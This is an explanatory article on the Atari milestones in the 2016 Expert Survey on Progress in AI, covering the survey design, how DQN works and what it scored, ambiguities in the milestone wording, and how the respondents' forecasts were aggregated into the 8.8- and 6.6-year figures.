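# The Atari milestones in the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

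## The survey and the state of Atari-playing AI in 2016

The Atari milestones are two of the 32 tasks in the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which machine learning researchers estimated when AI systems would be able to do each task. The all-games milestone is to outperform professional game testers on every Atari game without game-specific knowledge. The 20-minute milestone is to beat human novices on half of the games after 20 minutes of practice. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) combined the researchers' answers into a forecast, which gave a 50% chance of reaching the all-games milestone within 8.8 years of 2016 and the 20-minute milestone within 6.6 years.

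People still discuss these forecasts because anyone can check them, since an Atari game produces a score and each forecast has a date. The survey's best-known question asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Respondents gave even odds of this happening within 45 years, but there is no comparable score for measuring it. Grace and colleagues wrote that tasks forecast for the next decade would supply "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". In 2020 Agent57, a program from the AI company DeepMind, scored above the human baseline (for most games, a professional tester's score) on all 57 games of the standard benchmark, but people still disagree about whether that meets the milestone's wording.

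### Who answered, and how many

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) responded.

Surveys like this can attract people with strong views on the subject. To counter that, the team left the topic out of the invitation email, kept the questionnaire to about 12 minutes and, according to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, sent $250 to every tenth person who completed it. They also compared respondents with a random sample of 399 researchers who had not responded. On average, respondents had fewer citations (about 2,740 against 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Grace and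 colleagues call these differences small, which somewhat understates them. But they found that neither citations nor seniority predicted a person's forecast for human-level AI, so a somewhat junior sample probably did not shift the Atari answers much.

The small number of answers per task is a bigger worry. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the group's fuller account of the results, each respondent saw a random four of the 32 tasks, in one of two framings. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they estimated how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

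If all 352 people had answered questions about four of the 32 tasks, each task would have had 44 answers on average. The actual counts were mostly lower and uneven. For example, 24 people answered about beating top players at StarCraft 2, and 52 about working out the physical laws of a virtual world. The all-games milestone had 38 answers and the 20-minute milestone had 33. These were split between question framings, so the median for one framing is based on perhaps 15 to 20 people, and two or three unusual answers can move it. Because tasks were assigned at random, specialists in vision or statistics were as likely to get the Atari questions as people who built game-playing programs.

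### Atari games as a benchmark

The Atari 2600 is a home console from 1977. Its hardware is simple by today's standards, with 128 bytes of working memory, a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, and a one-button joystick that allows 18 actions. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) took an existing emulator, software that imitates the console on a modern computer, and gave learning programs a common way to connect to it. The environment sends the program the screen image and receives a joystick action. It also reads the game's score, and the change in score becomes the reward, which the program tries to maximize over time. The emulator runs at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times faster than real play, so a program can get through weeks of play in hours.

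Researchers chose Atari games largely because other people had made them. Researchers who design their own test problems can unintentionally design them to suit their methods. Over 500 games came out for the console, in genres from shooters to sports to puzzles, and their makers designed them to challenge people. Bellemare and colleagues also proposed tuning a method on a handful of games, then testing it on others not used for tuning. They used five games for tuning and 50 for testing. Good results across all the games would be some evidence of general competence, and this is the idea behind the survey's phrase "no game-specific knowledge".

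Their own first results were modest. They tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error from rewards, and gave it hand-designed features of the screen, such as which colours appeared in which tiles. The algorithm beat trivial strategies, like holding down a single action throughout, in 40 of 55 games. They thought Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game, needed high-level planning far beyond the methods they had.

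### How the deep Q-network learns

DeepMind published a first version of its deep Q-network (DQN) in 2013 and the well-known version in *Nature* in February 2015. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that DQN's advance was to go from raw pixels to joystick actions with no hand-designed features. The network estimates Q, the total future score a player can expect after taking a given action in a given situation and then playing as well as possible, with later points counting for less.

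Daley and Amato (2021), in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, rebuilt the program to run on an ordinary desktop computer and set out its procedure:

1. Screen images go into a neural network, which puts out one number for each joystick action, its current estimate of Q.
2. The program takes the action with the highest estimate, except that some of the time it acts at random. At the start of training every action is random. The share soon falls to 10% and stays there for 98% of the training.
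3. The game moves on, and the program stores what happened: the situation, the action, any change in score and the next situation. The store holds a million such experiences.
4. After every four actions the program draws 32 experiences at random from the store. For each one it compares its old estimate with a better-informed one, made up of the points it actually received plus its estimate for the best action in the next situation. It then adjusts the network slightly to shrink the gap.

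In symbols, each correction reduces the loss

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-) - Q(s, a; \theta)\right)^2$$

where $s$ and $a$ are the situation and action, $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The symbol $\theta^-$ marks an older copy of the weights, which the program refreshes every 10,000 steps so that the target does not shift with every correction. The random draws in step 4 matter too, because consecutive moments of a game look nearly alike and make poor training material in sequence. When DeepMind switched this "experience replay" off, performance fell severely, as Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported.

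Over many corrections, value estimates rise first for situations just before a score, then for the situations that lead to those. The discount limits how far back this reaches. DQN chose an action every four frames, or about 15 times per second of play, so a point one minute away counts for roughly one ten-thousandth of a point now.

DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, which is about 38 days of continuous play, or about 5.2 years across all 49 games. It trained a new network from scratch for each game, using the same design and settings, and a network trained on one game could not play another well. When researchers said that one program had learned dozens of Atari games, they meant that one learning procedure had produced 49 separately trained players.

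### What DQN scored

DeepMind expressed each result as a percentage, with random play at 0% and a professional human games tester at 100%:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{DQN score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

On this scale, DQN beat earlier machine learning methods in 43 of the 49 games. DeepMind counted a score of 75% or more as human-level, and DQN reached that in 29 games. It passed 100% in only 23 games, or 47%, which is the figure the survey gave respondents for the original DQN as context for the 20-minute milestone. The scores below come from the full list that Daley and Amato reprint.

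| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | DQN, % of human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,707% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 20,182 | 5,286 | 26% |
| Asteroids | 719 | 13,157 | 1,629 | 7% |
| Frostbite | 65.2 | 4,335 | 328.3 | 6% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 2.5% |
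| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

The highest percentages are somewhat suspect. In Video Pinball, the tester barely improved on random play, so almost any competent score becomes an enormous percentage. The Breakout result is better evidence of skill, because DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the brick wall so that the ball bounced around behind it. DQN generally did well in games where quick reactions earn points within seconds and badly in games where earning points takes a long series of moves. One exception was Asteroids, a shooting game with plenty of targets, where DQN scored only 7%.

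The percentages also depend on the test method. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) puts DQN at 733% on Boxing, less than half the figure above, in tests that started from positions in human play. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed how much evaluation methods had diverged across the field.

### The games that were left

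By the time the survey went out, DQN was no longer the best Atari program. On Asterix, a successor in the *Dueling Network Architectures* comparison scored 4,520% of human level, while DQN scored 50%. Miles Brundage, who kept a record of published Atari results, predicted in May 2016 that the best median score across the games would reach roughly 190–250% of human level by the end of the year. Two DeepMind papers later reported medians near the bottom and the top of that range. Typical performance was rising fast and fairly predictably, but the all-games milestone depends entirely on the worst games, which the median doesn't measure. On Asteroids, the best program in the *Dueling Network Architectures* comparison scored 4.5% of human level.

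Researchers gave two main accounts of what the hard games required. One was exploration. A program that explores only by pressing buttons at random will almost never complete a long sequence of correct moves, and if the score never changes, it has nothing to learn from. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, April 2016) made this diagnosis and proposed a two-level program in which the upper level sets intermediate goals and the lower level earns an internal reward for reaching them.

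Montezuma's Revenge was the standard example of a game that AI still played badly. The first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and most published programs scored close to zero and saw few of the rooms. In June 2016, while the survey was still open, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) described a program that received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. The program estimated how often it had seen screens like the current one, and the bonus shrank as that count grew. Within 50 million frames it regularly got through 15 rooms, and one run reached 6,600 points, more than the human tester's 4,367. Respondents who answered in May could not have known this. In early 2017 Brundage gave a 70% chance that some program would score above 120% of human level on the game by the end of that year.

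The other account was planning, and its example was Frostbite, the game named in the survey's all-games question. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding the water and bears, and must get inside the finished igloo before time runs out. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) argued that this takes a plan extended over time, with each floe as a sub-goal. It suggested that people manage this because they form a model of how the game works, which DQN does not do. Exploration is less of an obstacle in Frostbite, since the game awards points for each floe. Even then, the planning argument had a weakness. The paper itself noted that a later variant of DQN with a better replay method had already reached about 83% of the tester's score without any explicit planning.

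The paper's comparison of learning speeds has held up better as a description of the gap in 2016. The improved network needed 924 hours of play to reach 83%. It was at 19% after 116 hours, and after two hours, about as long as the tester had practised, it was below 3.5%, hardly better than random play. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and each then beat the tester's average score within 15 to 20 minutes of practice.

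## What the two Atari milestones say

For the all-games milestone, AI Impacts asked respondents when AI would "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". According to the questionnaire, this "includes games like Frostbite, which require planning to achieve sub-goals" and which "have posed problems for deep Q-networks". Two footnotes cite DeepMind's 2015 *Nature* paper on DQN, by Mnih and colleagues, and *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, by Lake and colleagues, which its footnote also dates to 2015.

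Respondents estimated when the task would become feasible, whether or not anybody had done it by then. Under the definition, a task is feasible if a top lab "could implement it in less than a year", and AI Impacts told respondents to "ignore the question of whether they would choose to". A published success therefore shows that the task was already feasible, perhaps for some time, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, since the labs may have had other priorities. The definition also puts no limit on cost, so a program that needs a whole data centre for months still counts if a rich lab could have it working within the year.

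### "Professional game testers"

The benchmark's tester scores come from Mnih and colleagues, who tested one person. *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) quotes the conditions. The tester used the same emulator as DQN, at normal speed, and could not pause, save or reload. The sound was off, because DQN had no sound either. After about two hours of practice on a game, the tester played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each, and the average became the score to beat.

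The tester is far below the level of the best players. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, looked up the human world records for 58 Atari games and put them on DeepMind's scale, where 100% is the tester's level. The median record was about 4,400%, though the record holders played for hours and the tester had five minutes. They describe the usual baseline as a beginner's and think it misleading to call a program superhuman for beating it. That objection is fair, but the milestone only mentions testers.

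A more relevant doubt is whether two hours of practice is enough to show how well a professional can play, because two members of Lake and colleagues' team beat the tester's Frostbite average within 20 minutes.

Researchers call DeepMind's percentage scale the human-normalized score. For Frostbite, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists 328.3 points for DQN, 4,334.7 for the tester and 65.2 for random play. DQN scored 263.1 points more than random play and the tester scored 4,269.5 more, so DQN's normalized score is 6.2%.

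Outperforming the tester normally means scoring above 100%, but not always. In *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), tests began from positions partway through a professional's games. On Video Pinball, the professional scored 15,641 points from those positions, less than the 20,452 from random play. DQN beat the professional with 20,228 points, but its score under the formula is about 5%, so only the raw scores show which did better.

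Time limits matter more. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that a good program never dies on easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, so its score is roughly proportional to how long it plays. It would score about six times as many points in a 30-minute test, which was usual by 2019, as in a five-minute test. The milestone sets no time limit, but a fair comparison would give the program no more time than the tester had.

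Even the tester's scores differ between publications. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) and *Double Q-learning* both credit their human scores to Mnih and colleagues, but the 2026 paper lists 12.1 points for Boxing and 42,055 for Seaquest, while *Double Q-learning* lists 4.3 and 20,182. With the 2026 figure for Boxing, DQN's 1,707% would drop to about 600%. DQN beats the tester at Boxing either way, but a program that only just beats the tester on its worst game could pass with one list and fail with the other.

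### "All Atari games"

This phrase could mean the 49 games on which DeepMind tested DQN, the 57 games of the later standard benchmark, or the more than 500 games released for the Atari 2600. It could even include games for Atari's other consoles.

The benchmark goes back to Bellemare and colleagues, who began with the 381 games on Wikipedia's list in July 2012. They kept the games that had their own Wikipedia page and a single-player mode, ran in their software, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. From the remaining 123, they drew 50 at random for testing. Their five tuning games brought the total to 55. DeepMind used 49 games for DQN, and *Double Q-learning* reported results on eight more, for a total of 57.

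Grace thinks that respondents probably had the benchmark in mind, or at most the Atari 2600. She also argues that the choice matters little, because a program that plays 50 randomly chosen games well can probably play the others. Random sampling supports this for nearly all games, but less well for all of them. Suppose that $k$ of the 123 eligible games defeat a program. The chance that a random draw of 50 contains none of them is

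$$\binom{123-k}{50} \Big/ \binom{123}{50}$$

which comes to 59% for one such game, 21% for three and 4% for six. A clean sweep of the 50 would make six hidden failures unlikely, but one or two would be no surprise. The definition of "feasible" helps here, since a lab would have a year to fix the stragglers. On the other hand, researchers have developed their methods on these same games for years, so the games are no longer a fresh sample. The draw also gives no direct evidence about the 258 titles that Bellemare and colleagues ruled out beforehand.

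On any of these readings, meeting the all-games milestone takes far more than a high typical score. Double DQN, the improved program in *Double Q-learning*, had a median of 114.7% over the 49 games, so it beat the tester on more than half of them. But it scored 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, 0.9% on Private Eye and 1.7% on Asteroids. Higher scores on the games it already won would not have brought it closer to the milestone.

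### "No game-specific knowledge"

Grace calls this phrase somewhat ambiguous. Researchers normally take such a rule to limit what people give the program, not what it learns by playing. *GDI* (2021), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes the aim as playing well in as many games as possible "without the use of game-specific information", and presents DQN as the first big success.

On that reading DQN passes, because although DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, each network learned its game entirely from play. What it learned was extremely specific, though. Lake and colleagues expected that changing the colours of objects would be enough to ruin its play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports tests of altered games. In Frostbite, three agents that had scored about 280 to 300 points scored between 4 and 11 when the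 ice floes were in new positions. These agents were weak players even in the original game, at around 5% of the tester's level. The result is still a reason to doubt that programs like this understand the game, but not a reason to fail them on this clause, which concerns the knowledge they start with.

Knowledge of a game can also enter a program through its settings. Bellemare and colleagues guarded against this by tuning on a few games and testing on others. One of their own methods showed why this was needed, doing reasonably well on the tuning games and much worse on the rest. Later work was less strict. *Massively Parallel Methods* chose its settings through an informal search on Breakout, Pong and Seaquest, then counted all three games in its results. This seems tolerable as long as every game gets the same settings, because shared settings can hold little information about any single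 game. Choosing new settings for each game would be harder to defend.

Toromanoff and colleagues object to two less obvious aids. During training, many programs, including DQN, treated the loss of a life as the end of the game. The programs also had access only to the joystick actions that do something in the game being played. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow, a successor to DQN, without either aid and with some randomness in the controls. Its median score as a percentage of the world records fell from 4.2% to 2.6%, although the randomness may explain part of the drop. DQN could fail the milestone on a strict reading of the clause because it had these aids, but respondents probably did not read it that strictly, since AI Impacts offered DQN's results as context without any such reservation.

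Language models are the hardest case because their huge training sets may well include guides to Frostbite that explain how to build the igloo. Nobody gave a model this text to help it play Frostbite, and it may never have played the game. But a guide to Frostbite is knowledge about that particular game, so a model trained on one has an advantage that the clause, read literally, rules out.

One reply is that people have the same advantage. Lake and colleagues think the tester had probably played some of the games before, and they stress that people never learn a game from scratch. But most of what people bring is general knowledge, such as the idea that falling into icy water is bad, and the clause allows that. One way to separate general knowledge from knowledge of a particular game would be to test on new games. A model cannot have read a guide to a game that came out after its training,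 and hobbyists were still writing games for the Atari 2600 more than thirty years after its release.

### Frostbite and the 2022 edit

"All Atari games" already includes Frostbite, so the sentence about it adds no condition, but it gave respondents an example of what makes some games hard. According to Lake and colleagues, landing on a white ice floe earns points, adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, after which it adds nothing more. Without the points for each white floe, DQN would have to complete an igloo by accident before it could learn that igloos are worth building.

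Frostbite was already a dated example when the survey went out. Lake and colleagues themselves mention a DQN variant that had reached 96% of the tester's score. A respondent who took Frostbite as the typical obstacle would have underestimated the difficulty of games like Montezuma's Revenge. The phrase "require planning" describes only the games, so a program that beat the tester at Frostbite without planning would still count.

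AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) changed the sentence slightly to say that such games "initially posed problems" for deep Q-networks. The 2023 questionnaire kept the new wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the changes between 2016 and 2022 as minor edits for accuracy. The task is the same, but the new phrase suggests that researchers have already dealt with the hard part, which could lead later respondents to give earlier dates.

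### The 20-minute milestone

The other milestone is to "outperform human novices on 50% of Atari games" with at most 20 minutes of "training play time" and, again, no game-specific knowledge. AI Impacts told respondents that the original DQN had a 47% success rate against professional testers and that its training took "hundreds of hours of play".

DQN had outperformed a stronger opponent than a novice on 23 of 49 games, almost the required share, so the difficulty lies in the speed of learning. Twenty minutes of play is 72,000 frames, about one part in 2,800 of DQN's training on each game. At one decision every four frames, that is 18,000 decisions, after which DQN was still choosing 98% of its actions at random.

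AI Impacts did not define a novice. Bellemare and colleagues had published average scores over five episodes for a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600 game, but they warned that these scores were not an accurate human benchmark. The table compares some of the beginner's scores with the tester's scores from *Double Q-learning*.

| Game | Random play | Beginner | Professional tester |
|---|---|---|---|
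| Asterix | 288 | 620 | 8,503 |
| Boxing | −1 | −2 | 4.3 |
| H.E.R.O. | 712 | 6,087 | 25,763 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 156 | 20,182 |
| Zaxxon | 0 | 820 | 9,173 |

On Boxing and Seaquest this beginner's scores were close to those of random play, so a program could win there with almost no skill. The wording leaves open whether the novices also get 20 minutes to practise, which could make them harder to beat. In Lake and colleagues' informal test, one Frostbite player scored 3,520 points after about five minutes of play and 7,810 after fifteen. The second score is well above the professional tester's average, so with equal practice a novice could be harder to beat than the tester on some games.

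The 20 minutes refer to play time, not computing time. An emulator at full speed can run through them in 12 seconds, and the program can then spend days analyzing that play. Running 100 copies for 20 minutes each should not meet the limit, because that adds up to 33 hours of play. Practice on other Atari games is harder to judge. It gives the program no knowledge specific to the game being tested, but it is still training play, so a strict reading would count it toward the 20 minutes.

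A program could meet either milestone without meeting the other. One that beats testers on every game after a month of play on each would meet the all-games milestone, but after 20 minutes it might be no better than random play. One that beats novices on 30 of the 57 games after 20 minutes but never scores a point in Montezuma's Revenge would meet only the 20-minute milestone. A respondent could therefore expect either milestone to come first without contradiction.

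### The random-game task

The 20-minute milestone is easy to confuse with another of the 32 tasks, in which a system gets under 10 minutes of practice on a computer game chosen at random, possibly a hard one, and has to reach roughly a novice's level.

| | All-games milestone | 20-minute milestone | Random-game task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | All Atari games | Half of Atari games | A random computer game |
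| Standard | Beat professional testers | Beat novices | Roughly match a novice |
| Practice on the game | No limit | 20 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Game-specific knowledge | Not allowed | Not allowed | No rule |
| Training on other games | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Allowed |

This task covers a far wider range of games than the Atari milestones, including games with three-dimensional worlds and stories that take dozens of hours to finish. But its wording explicitly allows the system to train on other games, so the system can start with years of gaming experience. It also has no clause about game-specific knowledge, so a language model that had read a guide to the game would be eligible, even if a strict reading excluded it from both Atari milestones.

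## When respondents expected the milestones, and how the 2017 paper reported it

When AI Impacts asked for dates, the typical respondent gave the 20-minute milestone an even chance of being feasible by 2021 and the all-games milestone an even chance by 2026. When it asked other respondents for probabilities, they gave the 20-minute milestone only a 40% chance by 2026. The table shows the medians AI Impacts published, which are the middle answers to each question before any curve fitting. Calendar years are counted from 2016.

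| Question | All-games milestone | 20-minute milestone |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed-probabilities framing** | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (2021) | 2 (2018) |
| Years until a 50% chance | 10 (2026) | 5 (2021) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 (2031) | 10 (2026) |
| **Fixed-years framing** | | |
| Chance within 10 years (2026) | 50% | 40% |
| Chance within 20 years (2036) | 60% | 75% |
| Chance within 50 years (2066) | 92.5% | 95% |

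Each number is the median answer to one question, so the three numbers for a milestone may come from different people. For the all-games milestone, Grace counted 19 people who gave dates and 20 who gave probabilities.

### What the framing changed

For the all-games milestone, both framings gave a 50% chance of success within ten years. Respondents who gave dates reached 90% only five years later, in 2031, while those who gave probabilities were still at 60% for 2036. The chance that AI would still be unable to do the task after 20 years was therefore under 10% in the first framing and 40% in the second.

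A rise of ten points between year 10 and year 20 is unusually small. Of the other 31 tasks, only Angry Birds has a smaller rise, and it started at 90%. Perhaps some respondents expected steady progress to deal with all the games soon, while others thought that a few games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, needed a breakthrough whose timing nobody could predict. But with 20 answers, the 60% could also result from chance in who got the question.

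For the 20-minute milestone, the forecasts from the two framings conflict much earlier. The people who gave dates put the chance of reaching it by 2026 at 90%, while the people who gave probabilities put it at 40%.

Even the order of the two milestones depends on the framing. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the forecast for 2026 was a 90% chance for the 20-minute milestone and 50% for the other. In the fixed-years framing, the 20-minute milestone was less likely than the other by 2026 (40% against 50%) but more likely by 2036 (75% against 60%). Hardly anyone compared the two directly, because each respondent got four random tasks and only about one in 80, or roughly four people in the whole survey, would have seen both.

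Throughout the survey, people who gave probabilities usually implied later dates than people who gave years. Grace (2017) reported that the median respondent thought either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks were more likely than not within ten years, depending on the framing. Those counts include tasks at exactly 50%, so the all-games milestone is in both, while the 20-minute milestone is only in the count of 28.

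The framing effect persisted in the 2023 survey. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines that survey's forecasts of when the job of retail salesperson could be automated. In the fixed-years framing, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities framing, about 85% of respondents gave a date before 2043 for a 50% chance.

Grace and colleagues knew of earlier research on such framing effects but found no clear guidance on which framing produces better forecasts, so they averaged over both.

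### How the answers became 8.8 years

The 8.8 and 6.6 years in the 2017 paper are aggregate medians. In its notes on the paper, AI Impacts explains that "median" there means the date at which an averaged probability curve reaches 50%. It does not mean the middle respondent's answer. Grace and colleagues calculated it in three steps:

1. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, giving a probability for every future year.
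2. They averaged the curves of all respondents, from both framings, year by year.
3. They found the year in which the average reached 50%.

The curves in step 1 come from the gamma distribution, a standard family of distributions for waiting times. Such a curve starts at zero, rises and levels off toward 100%:

$$F(t; k, \theta) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}\int_0^t x^{k-1} e^{-x/\theta}\,dx$$

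Here $t$ is the number of years from the survey, $k$ sets the shape of the curve and $\theta$ stretches it over a longer or shorter time. The factor $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 100%. If a person gave probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$ for years $t_1, t_2, t_3$, the best fit is the pair $k$ and $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left(p_j - F(t_j; k, \theta)\right)^2$$

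With $n$ respondents, the aggregate median is then the year $m$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(m) = 0.5$$

where $F_i$ is the fitted curve of respondent $i$.

For the all-games milestone, this method gave 8.8 years, although the raw median is ten years in both framings. The curve fitting probably does not explain the difference. Suppose a respondent gave exactly the fixed-probabilities medians of 10% at five years, 50% at ten and 90% at fifteen. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it cannot pass through all three points. The best fit gives about 7%, 53% and 87% at those dates and reaches 50% at about 9.7 years. For a respondent who gave the fixed-years medians, the best fit reaches 50% at about 11 years. The average of the two curves reaches 50% at almost exactly ten years.

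The averaging can bring the date forward much more. Suppose that only three people had answered, with these invented forecasts:

| Invented respondent | Year of a 50% chance | Chance by year 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 90% |
| B | 10 | 35% |
| C | 12 | 30% |

The median date is ten years. But the average chance by year 9 is 51.7%, so the averaged curve passes 50% shortly before year 9, even though two of the three people expect a later date. A's forecast for that year is 40 points above 50%, while B's and C's are only 15 and 20 points below it. The size of these gaps affects the average but not the median, which depends only on how many people are on each side. The real answers presumably had a similar pattern, with some respondents confident of an early date and the others giving it a fair chance.

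The 6.6 years for the 20-minute milestone falls between the two groups' answers. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the raw median is five years. In the fixed-years framing, a straight line between 40% at ten years and 75% at twenty reaches 50% at about 13 years. The 8.8-year figure, by contrast, is earlier than the raw median of either group.

### How much the method matters

Adamczewski tested these choices on the 2023 survey's forecasts for human-level AI and for several occupations. The method of combining individual forecasts made a large difference. In every case he plotted, the median of the individual curves gave lower probabilities than the mean for the early years and higher ones later. This fits the Atari result, where the mean gives an earlier 50% date than the middle respondents did.

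He prefers the median, but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. His main reason is convenience, since the median curve is the same whether one combines probabilities for each year or years for each probability. He also discusses a third method, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. For the three invented respondents, the group's chance by year 9 would be 35% with the median, 52% with the ordinary mean and 56% with the geometric mean of the odds.

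Adamczewski found that the choice of curve made almost no difference to his results, even though some of the individual fits were very poor. One person had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted gamma curve turned this into 99.98%. When he tried other curves that matched all three of each person's answers exactly, the averaged curve barely changed. In the bad fits he examined, the largest error was always at the 10% or 90% answer, which is reassuring for a 50% figure like 8.8 years. With only 38 respondents, though, a few bad fits could matter more than in the larger groups he studied.

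The decimal in 8.8 also looks too precise for so few respondents. Grace and colleagues list no margin of error for the individual tasks. If respondents' probabilities for year 9 typically differed from the average by 30 percentage points, the average of 38 answers would have a standard error of about five points. If the averaged curve rose by about five points a year at that stage, the median would have a standard error of about a year. An aggregate median of 8.8 years would then be hard to distinguish from one of ten.

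### What the paper printed

Grace and colleagues list all 32 tasks in an appendix table, with the number of respondents and the aggregate median for each. The all-games milestone appears as "All Atari Games" and the 20-minute milestone as "Novice Play at half of Atari Games in 20 Minutes". In the abstract, they convert medians like these to calendar dates by adding them to 2016 and rounding, so 9.6 years for writing a high-school essay becomes 2026. The same method gives 2025 for the all-games milestone and 2023 for the 20-minute milestone.

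The paper's timeline chart shows only 18 of the tasks, including the all-games milestone but not the 20-minute one. Grace and colleagues chose tasks that they could describe accurately with a short label, so a task's inclusion is not evidence that they trusted its forecast more. The label "All Atari Games" doesn't mention that the program had to beat professional testers without using game-specific knowledge.

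For each task, the chart has a bar from the year when the averaged curve reaches 25% to the year when it reaches 75%. The length of the all-games bar can be roughly estimated by averaging the two curves fitted to the raw medians. That average reaches 25% after about six years and 75% after about sixteen, or in 2022 and 2032. The actual bar is probably longer, because individual respondents' answers differ more than the two medians do. It combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people, and is not a margin of error for the 8.8 years.

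The appendix table also allows a comparison with the other game-playing tasks. Here its figures stand beside the raw medians from AI Impacts.

| Task | Respondents | Years until a 50% chance (raw median) | Chance within 10 years (raw median) | Aggregate median, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds, better than the best players | 39 | 4 | 90% | 3 |
| StarCraft 2, beating the best players at least half the time | 24 | 5 | 70% | 6 |
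| 20-minute milestone | 33 | 5 | 40% | 6.6 |
| All-games milestone | 38 | 10 | 50% | 8.8 |
| Random computer game, at novice level | 44 | 10 | 25% | 12.4 |
| Go, with as few practice games as the best humans | 42 | 8.5 | 10% | 17.6 |

The two framings produced very different answers for the Go task, which the aggregate median doesn't show. The task was to match the best players with a human amount of practice. According to the questionnaire, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. The aggregate median for the task is 17.6 years, twice that of the all-games milestone. Yet the respondents who gave dates expected it slightly sooner than the all-games milestone, at 8.5 years against ten. The aggregate median is later because the other half of the sample gave the task only a 10%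 chance within ten years.

The 20-minute milestone, the random-game task and the Go task all require a program to learn from little practice. Respondents expected the 20-minute milestone first in both framings, which makes sense because it requires much less than the other two.

### Discrepancies in the published figures

Grace later counted 19 and 20 responses, a total of 39, which is one more than the 38 in the paper. The team may have been unable to use one person's answer in the curve fitting, but neither source explains the difference. A single respondent would rarely change the aggregate median by much.

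The other discrepancy, which could have mattered more, is in the fixed years. The paper's method description lists them as 10, 25 and 50, but according to AI Impacts the questions about tasks used 10, 20 and 50. This looks like an error in the text. If the team had used 25 in its calculations, it would have placed each person's 20-year probability five years too late, and the fitted curves would have risen too slowly. The effect on the 50% date for the all-games milestone would probably be small, since the median respondent had already reached 50% at ten years.

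The appendix table also cuts off the StarCraft description after "at least 50". In the full question, the program had to win at least 50% of the time "given a video of the screen". Someone comparing StarCraft with the Atari milestones from the paper alone would therefore miss that the StarCraft program also had to play from screen images.

The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2018. The abstract of this version, in *Viewpoint* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, has the same headline forecasts as the 2017 abstract. Grace and colleagues' note on the accepted manuscript mentions only a "minor update to refer to related work", which gives no reason to think the Atari figures changed.

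### Nine years in the press

Altmetric, which tracks online attention to research, ranked the paper 16th among the most discussed articles of 2017, according to Grace and colleagues' page at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Little of this attention went to the Atari forecasts. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* summarizes 23 pieces of coverage, and the summaries mention Go twice but never Atari. Outlets mostly emphasized jobs, the gap between Asian and North American respondents, and the 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

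Lubin's article, *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*, listed figures for 18 tasks, most of them with decimals, but left out both Atari milestones. It also described the dates as the point when "the median response" gave a 50% chance. That is an easy mistake to make with a table column headed "median". For the all-games milestone, it would have meant reporting the middle answer as 8.8 years instead of ten.

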